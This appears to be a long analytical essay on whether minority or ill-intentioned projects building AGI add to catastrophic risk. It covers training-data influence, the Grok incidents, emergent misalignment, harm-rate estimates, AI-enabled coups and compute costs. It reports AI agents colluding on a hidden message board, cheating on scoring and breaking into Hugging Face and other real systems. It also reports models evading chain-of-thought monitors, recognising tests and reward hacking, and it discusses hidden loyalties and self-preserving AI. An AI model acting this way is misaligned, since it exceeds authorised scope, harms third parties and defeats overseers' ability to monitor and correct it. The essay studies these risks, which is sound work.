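Some influence on a model comes from people who had no connection with it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched an open collection of Chinese-language training text for passages that matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

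To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, further on news articles that the Chinese state had scripted. After only 6,400 of these articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. The original model answered yes to the question "Is China an autocracy?", but after 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country.

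Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 political questions about China in both Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants compare them without labels. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. In a comparison of 37 countries, models tended to give more favourable answers about governments with tighter media control when the question was in the country's own language.

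The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models. But the experiment with Llama 2 shows that the mechanism works, and there is no reason to think OpenAI wanted its model to favour the Chinese Communist Party. A state influenced an American company's system without owning or funding it, and probably without trying to.

Users also influence what a model says. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that all 21 models tested by researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil shifted towards the user's own bias. A model that agrees with whoever is talking to it hasn't taken on a firm political programme from its maker.

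This evidence all concerns what models say about politics. A model that describes a dictator favourably may not be inclined to help one take power, and nobody has shown that the two are linked. The evidence therefore supports the claim that makers, governments and users can influence the political opinions a system expresses, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a future AGI would pursue its maker's ambitions.

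### Grok in 2025

Three episodes involving Grok bear more directly on the claim because they concern a particular owner's opinions. Musk controls both xAI, which runs Grok, and X, the social network where the chatbot replies to users in public.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Musk, who was born there, had made similar claims. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this violated its internal policies. It promised to publish the prompts and to stop employees changing them without review.

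In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model. The update, which xAI said was active for 16 hours, included instructions for Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

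The third episode began a day or so later, after the release of Grok 4. Users noticed that when they asked for its opinion on subjects like the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt to discourage this.

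If xAI's account is right, the third case is the most interesting, because nobody told Grok to agree with its owner. Grok inferred who owned it and, from that, whose views to follow. A future system could do the same even if its owner had never thought to give it political instructions, or would have been embarrassed to write them down.

In the May incident, one person with access to the prompt was apparently able to change what a chatbot told a very large audience. For a few hours, that person's aims mattered more than those of everyone who had trained the model. An account of the creators' aims therefore has to allow for a single employee acting alone.

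Nobody outside xAI has fully checked these explanations, and the company had an obvious interest in blaming a rogue change or faulty software. The episodes also show how imperfect an owner's control can be. In June 2025, Musk publicly complained that Grok was repeating the mainstream press when it gave an answer about political violence that he considered false, which suggests that he could not simply transfer his opinions to the model. It is also hard to believe that he wanted Grok to call itself MechaHitler, which was a commercial embarrassment.

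### When narrow training spreads

Developers can also get a much worse system than they asked for. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks. In every example, a user made an ordinary request for code and the answer contained a security flaw, with no warning or explanation.

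As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. Across a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

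They also trained models on three other sets of examples to find out what caused the change.

| Extra training | Effect outside the task |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in reply to ordinary requests | Broad misalignment |
| Secure code | No similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching | No similar misalignment |
| Examples of obeying harmful requests | More obedience to harmful requests, but no similar misalignment |

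The code in the third row was the same, so bad code alone can't have caused the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the examples. Secretly giving people dangerous code looks like something a malicious assistant would do, so the model becomes more like one in general.

Other experiments have produced similar results. Betley and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect after training a model only on lists of numbers. Another model, instructed to be "evil and misaligned", had written the lists, which often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. In a review of later work, they report that other groups got misalignment rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Researchers have found the effect in models from several companies, and it is usually stronger in larger models.

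Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, confirmed that the effect is broad but found that it varies considerably between questions. A model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so the damage depends partly on what the model was already like. They also tried different training schedules to teach the narrow task at least as well with less general harm, but found no strong example.

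This means that a minority project that trains a system to do one kind of harm may get a system that does other kinds too. A criminal group that trained a model to cheat its customers could end up with one that also gives the group terrible advice. Other people could also suffer, since a generally hostile system may do damage that no one wanted.

In the last row of the table, models that had learned to obey harmful requests did not become malicious in general, so a project that wants an obedient weapon may be able to get one by training directly for obedience. Emergent misalignment is a bigger obstacle to training a system to deceive than to training it to follow orders.

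These experiments support only limited conclusions. They used few questions, and another model judged which answers were misaligned. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse rather than directed at a goal, and they caution that their tests may not predict practical harm. A model can say that AI should rule the world without doing any of the extensive planning that a takeover would require. Betley and colleagues also report another group's findings that at least three quarters of the code examples had to be insecure to produce the effect, and that a small amount of further training on harmless examples noticeably reduced it.

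### More harmful or less harmful than its makers

If a project succeeds in passing on its aims, the system could do much more harm than its makers could, because it is more capable. A bitter person with no scientific training can't design a weapon that kills millions, but an AGI with the same bitterness might. Copies of the system could add to the harm. Bengio points out that a single trained AI at the level of top researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of instances that never stop working.

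A project with an intent-aligned AGI would also need fewer human accomplices. People who want to seize a country have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse, leak the plan or change sides. Google employees who objected to Project Maven, for example, made it harder for the company to continue. An AGI that could do these people's work would remove much of this protection. This matters most for partisan projects, because seizing and holding power takes so many people.

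A model trained on human writing learns a lot about ordinary decency before its builder gives it any special instructions. Betley and colleagues found that even models trained to write insecure code still usually refused explicitly harmful requests. A builder with bad aims might have to work hard to remove this resistance, and might do it badly. But it would be unwise to count on this, because the resistance comes at least partly from companies' deliberate safety training, which a hostile project would leave out. The safeguards of today's models can also often be removed with modest extra training, so anyone who controls a model's parameters has a good chance of removing them.

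Third, the system might do harm that its makers did not want. Bengio describes a system with a main goal and a written set of safety constraints. If the system can easily achieve the goal within any reasonable reading of the constraints, no problem arises. If it can't, it will search for readings that satisfy the letter of the constraints but defeat their purpose, as lawyers look for loopholes. A company that asked for revenue within the law might get forms of fraud that the law does not yet cover. The company did not want fraud, but its indifference to outsiders would make it slow to notice and stop it.

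If a minority project fails to pass on its aims to its system, the consequences depend on the kind of project. A hostile project can hardly get a system worse than the one it wanted, and may get a harmless one. A partisan project needs living subjects, so failure could be worse than success even for its victims. For an indifferent company, nearly all of the catastrophic risk comes from failure. Assuming that each system is exactly as harmful as its makers would therefore overstate the danger from some projects and understate it from others.

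Bengio mentions self-preservation as a harmful aim that may be relatively simple to pass on. A small minority of people who would welcome AI overlords, perhaps because they value intelligence above humanity, could give a system a strong goal of preserving itself. The system would then have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, and perhaps to control people or get rid of them so that nobody could. Its builders would only need to make it capable enough and give it this goal, without solving the hard problem of describing what is good for people.

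### Good alignment and bad operators

An alignment method that makes a well-meaning operator's system safer would work just as well for a dictator. For example, Goertzel intends GOLEM, his proposed AGI design, to be "steadfast", meaning that it would keep its original goals while becoming radically more intelligent. This property is excellent if the original goals are good, but it would also prevent a system with bad goals from ever abandoning them.

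Bengio accepts that solving the control problem would not remove this danger. Even if people knew how to control a superintelligence, he writes, they would still lack political institutions to ensure that no person, company or government abused it. He wants work on both problems, because nobody can yet reliably make an AGI behave morally or even as its developers intend.

On a more pessimistic version of the argument, intent-aligned AGI would almost certainly lead to catastrophe eventually, whoever controlled it first. Its operators would have enormous power. They might use the system as a weapon, or to build a dictatorship whose surveillance could defeat any opposition. A dictator might also hand more and more authority to the system until nobody could take it back. Even if the first operators were kind, power might corrupt them, or others might replace them.

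The argument rests on Bostrom's distinction between transition risks and state risks. Misalignment is mainly a transition risk, which largely disappears once people learn to align AGI and do so. Abuse is a state risk, which lasts as long as the technology does. If the chance of catastrophic abuse were 1% every year, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 10%.

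Those figures assume that the annual chance never falls. If it began at 1% and halved every ten years as institutions improved, the total chance would never exceed about 18%. That would still be a terrible risk, but it is far from near-certainty. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on whether societies could learn to restrain AGI operators faster than the operators learned to escape restraint.

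One radical proposal for avoiding the problem is for liberal democracies to build AGI with goals of its own, rather than intent-aligned AGI. These systems would respect human rights and help people to flourish, but would resist any individual or small group trying to take control. AGI would become a long-lasting public institution. Universities and constitutional courts are partial models, because academic norms make it harder for a powerful person to dictate results, and a court can refuse a president's demands.

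The proposal is attractive because the system itself would refuse to help a leader break the law. Ordinary regulation could restrict access to AGI to elected leaders and limit what they may do with it, but an intent-aligned system would still help a leader who broke the law, like an army that puts its commander's wishes above the constitution. Other people would then have to stop a leader who had an AGI.

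Several AGI operators could keep one another in check, as rival states do. This might prevent any one of them from ruling the world, but it would not help the subjects of a local dictator. Deterrence could also be less stable than with nuclear weapons, because the use of a nuclear bomb is usually obvious, while a government could plausibly deny an AGI attack that worked through manipulation and sabotage.

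A more serious objection is that a system which can refuse a tyrant can also refuse people who are trying to fix a mistake. If its builders have given it slightly wrong values, they will want to correct them, and the system may mistake this for an attempt to take control. Somebody also has to choose the values, so the proposal moves the question about creators' aims to an earlier stage and makes the answer harder to change. Its goal is also vague. A healthy partnership between humanity and an independent machine is much harder to define than "do what the operator wants", which is itself difficult to achieve.

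A system could follow its operators in most matters but refuse a limited set of actions, such as helping to overthrow an elected government, while still allowing an accountable body to correct it or shut it down. This would extend current practice, since leading companies already train their models to refuse some harmful requests. It would protect the public fairly well against a customer who wanted to misuse a respectable company's AGI.

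Neither approach would do much about a minority project that builds its own system. A general who wants an obedient AGI has no reason to install a conscience that might overrule him, and would remove any refusals he found. Democracies could try to build their independent AGI first and use it for defence, or share its economic benefits only with those who respect human rights. But they would have to win a race, and hurrying would raise the chance that their own system was catastrophically misaligned.

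## How much safer the systems of well-meaning projects are

A minority project is a special concern only if its AGI would be more likely to cause a catastrophe than other projects' AGI. A project's harm rate is the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe, given that the project has built it and nobody stops it. If harm rates are similar across projects, it hardly matters who builds AGI, and a regulator worried about the minority should worry about AGI in general.

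A system may escape its makers' control and do something terrible that they never wanted, or it may obey people who want something terrible. If m is the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, and u is the chance that people who have kept control use the system to cause a catastrophe, then

harm rate = m + (1 − m) × u

Bad aims mostly raise u. Suppose u is 50% for a hostile project and 2% for a well-meaning one. If m is 10% for both, their harm rates are 55% and about 12%. If m is 95% for both, the rates are 97.5% and about 95%, so it makes little difference who is in charge. The gap therefore depends largely on how hard AGI is to control and on whether careful developers are any better at controlling it.

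Experts disagreed about this long before there were systems worth testing. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference for *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). They asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass for a person in conversation came from an open-source project, the American military, or a company focused on profit. Four people put the chance below 20% for all three developers, and four put it above 60% for all three. Only four gave identical figures for the three, so most thought the developer made some difference, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Some worried more about the machine itself and others about people misusing it, which is roughly the difference between m and u.

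The survey is now mainly of historical interest, although the disagreement it found has lasted. Its sample of 21 people at a specialist conference was tiny and unusual, and they were guessing about machines quite unlike today's.

### Two views about control

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who together lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that m is close to 100% for any project that builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Developers can train a model until it behaves well, but they can't choose exactly what it comes to want. The book compares this to evolution, which selected people for liking energy-rich food, yet people later invented artificial sweeteners that provide little or no energy. An AI that gained options it never had in training might depart just as far from what its makers intended.

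Developers could not fix this by trial and error either, because they can practise only on systems too weak to take over. The first system strong enough to take over would be the first real test of their methods, and nobody would survive to learn from a failure.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the result is the same whether a project's founder is kind or cruel. A well-meaning project could still decide not to build the system, but that would lower its chance of reaching AGI, not its harm rate.

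The rival view is that careful work reduces m substantially even though nobody can prove a system is safe. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in detail that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit much of the harm if a model were misaligned anyway. Imperfect precautions can make harm unlikely when combined. If training fails one time in ten and monitoring misses one failure in ten, both fail one time in a hundred, provided the failures are independent.

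Testing and monitoring may not be independent safeguards, because a model clever enough to hide its aims during testing might also be clever enough to evade monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. These are close to the failures that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

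The two views lead to somewhat different predictions. If care works, more careful developers should have better-behaved models, most failures should come from precautions that developers left out, and models should keep behaving well as they become more capable. If control is impossible, precautions may still work on weak models but should become less reliable as capability grows. A well-behaved chatbot is compatible with both views. The behaviour of the most capable models is more informative, and a good deal of evidence about it emerged in 2026.

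### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but in July 2026 its models broke into another company's computer systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of the break-in. OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

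OpenAI used 898 tasks to test how well several models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can operate a computer and work alone for long periods, and intended them to work in isolation. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

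Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Most of those on the board were stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They were trying to cheat, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. They had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack did not improve their results.

Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong, and a few refused to take part. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, paused, and then carried on when another agent posted "GO". But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% quickly joined. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought helping the group would be useful. The models had learned something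 like OpenAI's rules, but had not learned to put them first.

OpenAI's training may have made this worse. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, elaborate cheating became more common, and OpenAI then accidentally reinforced it while trying to reward success. A project with bad aims could easily make the same mistake, which suggests that m depends more on technique than on intentions.

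Other details suggest that care helps. OpenAI ran these tests without precautions that it used elsewhere. It later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold in the setup that ChatGPT's users get. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both findings are OpenAI's own, and it improved its monitoring with hindsight, so they may exaggerate what it would have caught in July.

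A company with good precautions can also fail to act on the warnings they produce. An internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what these signs meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the company concluded the attack on Hugging Face was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

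OpenAI then paused some training and extended its monitoring. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that cared only about revenue might well have released it, so this is decent evidence that concern for safety affects which models are released. But OpenAI had already built the model, and the main model behind the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been publicly released when they did so.

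### Three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided the test environment.

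The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest | Recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems |
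| An unreleased research model, the newest | Broke into a real company's application, worked out that it was real, and stopped |

Anthropic finds the order encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The tasks differed, and the newest model might have behaved worse in Opus 4.7's position.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Developers give their models so much work that even this low rate could lead to many break-ins, about 43 for every million similar runs. None of the six was anywhere near a catastrophe, however, and nobody knows how to convert a rate of small break-ins into a rate of catastrophes.

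Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, since the models were doing their assigned task under a false belief. This description fits the newest model fairly well and Opus 4.7 less well, although in two of its runs Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In any case, a harm rate includes catastrophes caused by a badly configured computer, so a well-meaning project has to get its operations right as well as its model's values.

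### What developers reported that autumn

A newer model from a careful developer is not necessarily safer. Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" three weeks later. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

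The rating for Mythos 5.2 was still "low" in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of AI companies, tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), although he complained that such judgements come down to "vibes".

"Low" could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute examined eight developers and found no public plans that put quantitative bounds on the risk of losing control, so nobody can take harm rates directly from the companies' own documents.

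OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, contains more worrying evidence. Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

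Mowshowitz argues that similar scores under these conditions mean that OpenAI is losing ground. This is plausible, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere, though it would not necessarily misbehave outside them. The trend is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, and it counts somewhat against the view that current precautions need only modest improvement.

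Some of the companies' own staff are also worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the most capable unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. Mills does not name her sources, and worried employees may be more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

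David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, publicly explained why he was leaving when he resigned. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that alignment is a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, because "we don't know how" to solve it. Robinson also complained that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. His complaint implies that more care would help a good deal with present systems, but his point about science implies that care will not be enough for much more capable ones.

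### Comparing one developer with another

Comparing projects directly requires giving their systems the same test. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs one for reward hacking, or getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task properly. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The test repeats each of 25 such scenarios several times. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

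| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also had the best grades in the 2026 safety index, as one would expect if a developer's care makes its models safer. But Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and the worst of them cheated more often than xAI's, even though xAI failed the index. Evidently, a developer's general attitude to safety still allows large differences between its models.

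How a developer trains a model seems to explain some of these differences. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. The rates varied sharply with the style of post-training, the training a model receives after learning to predict text. A project with no concern for humanity could copy a training method that reduces cheating, and would have a commercial reason to, since customers don't want agents that delete their files.

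These figures measure how often models cheated in tests, and they can't be converted into rates of harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody has shown that it is 78 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The model with the lowest score is also, its developer says, unusually good at noticing tests, so it may cheat more when it isn't being tested. The table covers only well-known companies with customers to please, and a group with harmful aims, such as a doomsday cult, would not submit its model.

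Records of real incidents have a different bias, because they depend heavily on who looks for failures and publishes them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from tests, fabricated results and actions that users did not want. Anthropic found its three breaches by searching, and neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed. A careless developer with the same breaches could have reported none and looked safer.

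Even careful companies do not disclose everything. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with access to the models and the training data.

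The evidence indicates that today's models behave differently depending on their developer, but it does not show whether that difference will persist in much more capable systems. Its relevance also depends on the minority project. A company that cares only about revenue has a low u, so its harm rate exceeds a well-meaning project's mainly if it is worse at keeping control. A hostile project can have a much higher harm rate even if its engineers are as careful as Anthropic's.

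### Seizing power from inside a leading project

A well-meaning project's u is not zero, because some people inside it may want things that the organisation does not. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The plotters might be executives of an AI company, military officers or a head of state. AI would help them partly by reducing the number of human accomplices they need.

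They might also use hidden loyalties, training a model to appear to serve its users normally while secretly working for somebody else. A senior employee at a leading company might do this to a model that ministries and armed forces later adopt. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a disloyal model could pass the loyalty on, so one act of tampering could affect many later systems. The project's public aims, and even the sincere aims of nearly everyone at the project, would then be a poor guide to what its systems might do.

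A hidden loyalty would also undermine ordinary safety testing, because the model would have been built to pass the tests. In its August risk report, Anthropic judges the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment to be low. That judgement concerns its current models, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a company's confidence in its own staff is justified.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe the danger of exclusive access, in which a few people with AI far ahead of anyone else's could use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy before others had any defence. This is less hypothetical than it was because, according to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. She says some people want the most capable systems to stay inside the companies, but an Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't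 make it safe." It would keep the systems away from criminals but leave them with a small number of insiders.

The risk that an insider will attempt a takeover grows with the number of people who have enough access to try. If 20 people had that access, and each had a 0.5% chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or about 9.5%. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the 20 people decide independently, but it shows how an organisation full of trustworthy people can still carry a noticeable risk.

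Attempting a coup is much easier than succeeding, because plotters would have to get past colleagues, the police, the armed forces and rivals with capable AI of their own. In 2025, somebody at xAI apparently changed Grok's instructions without permission, and users noticed quickly. A competent plotter would be harder to catch. No one has carried out a coup of this kind, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar rely on analysis of how one could happen. A bloodless coup would also fall short of Sotala and Yampolskiy's threshold of ten million deaths, although the regime that followed might eventually cause that many.

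A developer can make such a plot harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful capabilities among several groups that can check one another. A well-meaning project has good reason to adopt these measures, partly to protect itself from its own leaders. A project whose founder wants to rule will not adopt them, and he doesn't need to hide the system's loyalty to him from employees who joined to help him.

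## Whether a minority project could build AGI

A project with terrible aims adds little to the risk if it can't build anything dangerous. The risk also depends on the project's reach probability, the chance that it builds AGI while its system could still do great harm. That chance depends on what AGI requires, whether the project can build, copy or steal what it needs, and how far behind the leaders it would be.

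Nobody knows exactly what building AGI would require. The best guide is what it took to build today's leading models, but that could be an underestimate or an overestimate. AGI might need far more computing power than anyone has now, or a better algorithm might make it cheap to build.

### What the leading models took

Developers measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, publishes estimates of this figure, along with a capability score that combines many benchmarks.

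| Model | Developer | Released | Training (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 133 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, a Chinese company | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 |

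Epoch AI calls its estimates of computing power for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Even if they are wrong by a factor of three, Moonshot got a similar score with far less computing power, though it had the advantage of coming later.

These figures allow a rough estimate of training costs. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice and rents each chip for $2 an hour, training Kimi K2.5 would take about 4 million chip-hours and cost $8 million, while training Grok 4 would cost about $700 million. A hobbyist with a single H100 would need about 460 years to train Kimi K2.5.

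Those sums cover only the final training run. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so the total cost is several times larger.

The largest AI data centers keep growing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at about 1,037 megawatts in November, which is more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene site has 824. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing power, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips. Two of the sites OpenAI plans to have by 2030 will cost about $60 billion each.

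Staff are cheap by comparison. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, so a hundred would cost $35 million a year. But spending more doesn't quickly increase the number of people who have trained a leading model, and a hostile project would have particular trouble hiring them, since few would knowingly help to wipe out humanity. A company that merely ignored outsiders' welfare could recruit much more easily.

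Data and algorithms are harder to keep scarce. Much of the text used to train models is public, although developers also need many practice tasks that models can learn from by trial and error. New algorithmic ideas spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several rivals released similar models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering.

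### Training from scratch

A hobby group cannot train a leading model from scratch. A doomsday cult with $10 million might rent enough chips for one modest training run, but it couldn't pay for the experiments needed to make the run succeed.

A minority project could build AGI if its founder were wealthy enough. Musk launched xAI in 2023, and two years later Grok 4 scored about as high as any model then available. The company is now part of SpaceX, and Musk says he is "highly confident" that SpaceX could build 10 gigawatts of data centres in 2027 alone. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* reports that outside analysts think he could do it if a great deal goes right. xAI's rise shows that one very rich person can put a new company among the leaders within a few years, though only a handful of people are rich enough to try. It is not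 evidence about the company's aims.

States have the money, but most lack the chips. A study of more than 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025, quoted by Human Progress, found that the United States owned about 75% of the computing power and that industry's share worldwide had risen to 80%. China is the obvious rival. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a site in Inner Mongolia running on Huawei chips has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 77,000 H100 equivalents. This is slightly less than the world's largest site had in August 2024.

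Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't make up for the disadvantage, though it admits that its evidence is limited. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Poorer companies could invent better methods or reproduce the leaders' ideas, but the leaders can also reproduce theirs, run more experiments and pay higher salaries.

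A project that trails the leader could still build AGI, however. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14 months. If that pattern continued until the leader built AGI, a determined Chinese state project would build it within about a year.

### Starting from an open-weight model

A project can also avoid most of the cost by downloading an open-weight model and adapting it. The model's developer then can't monitor or ban the project, withdraw the model, or stop the project from removing the model's safeguards.

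Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It repeatedly re-estimated the scores from resampled benchmark results, and counted the leading model as significantly better if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of these trials.

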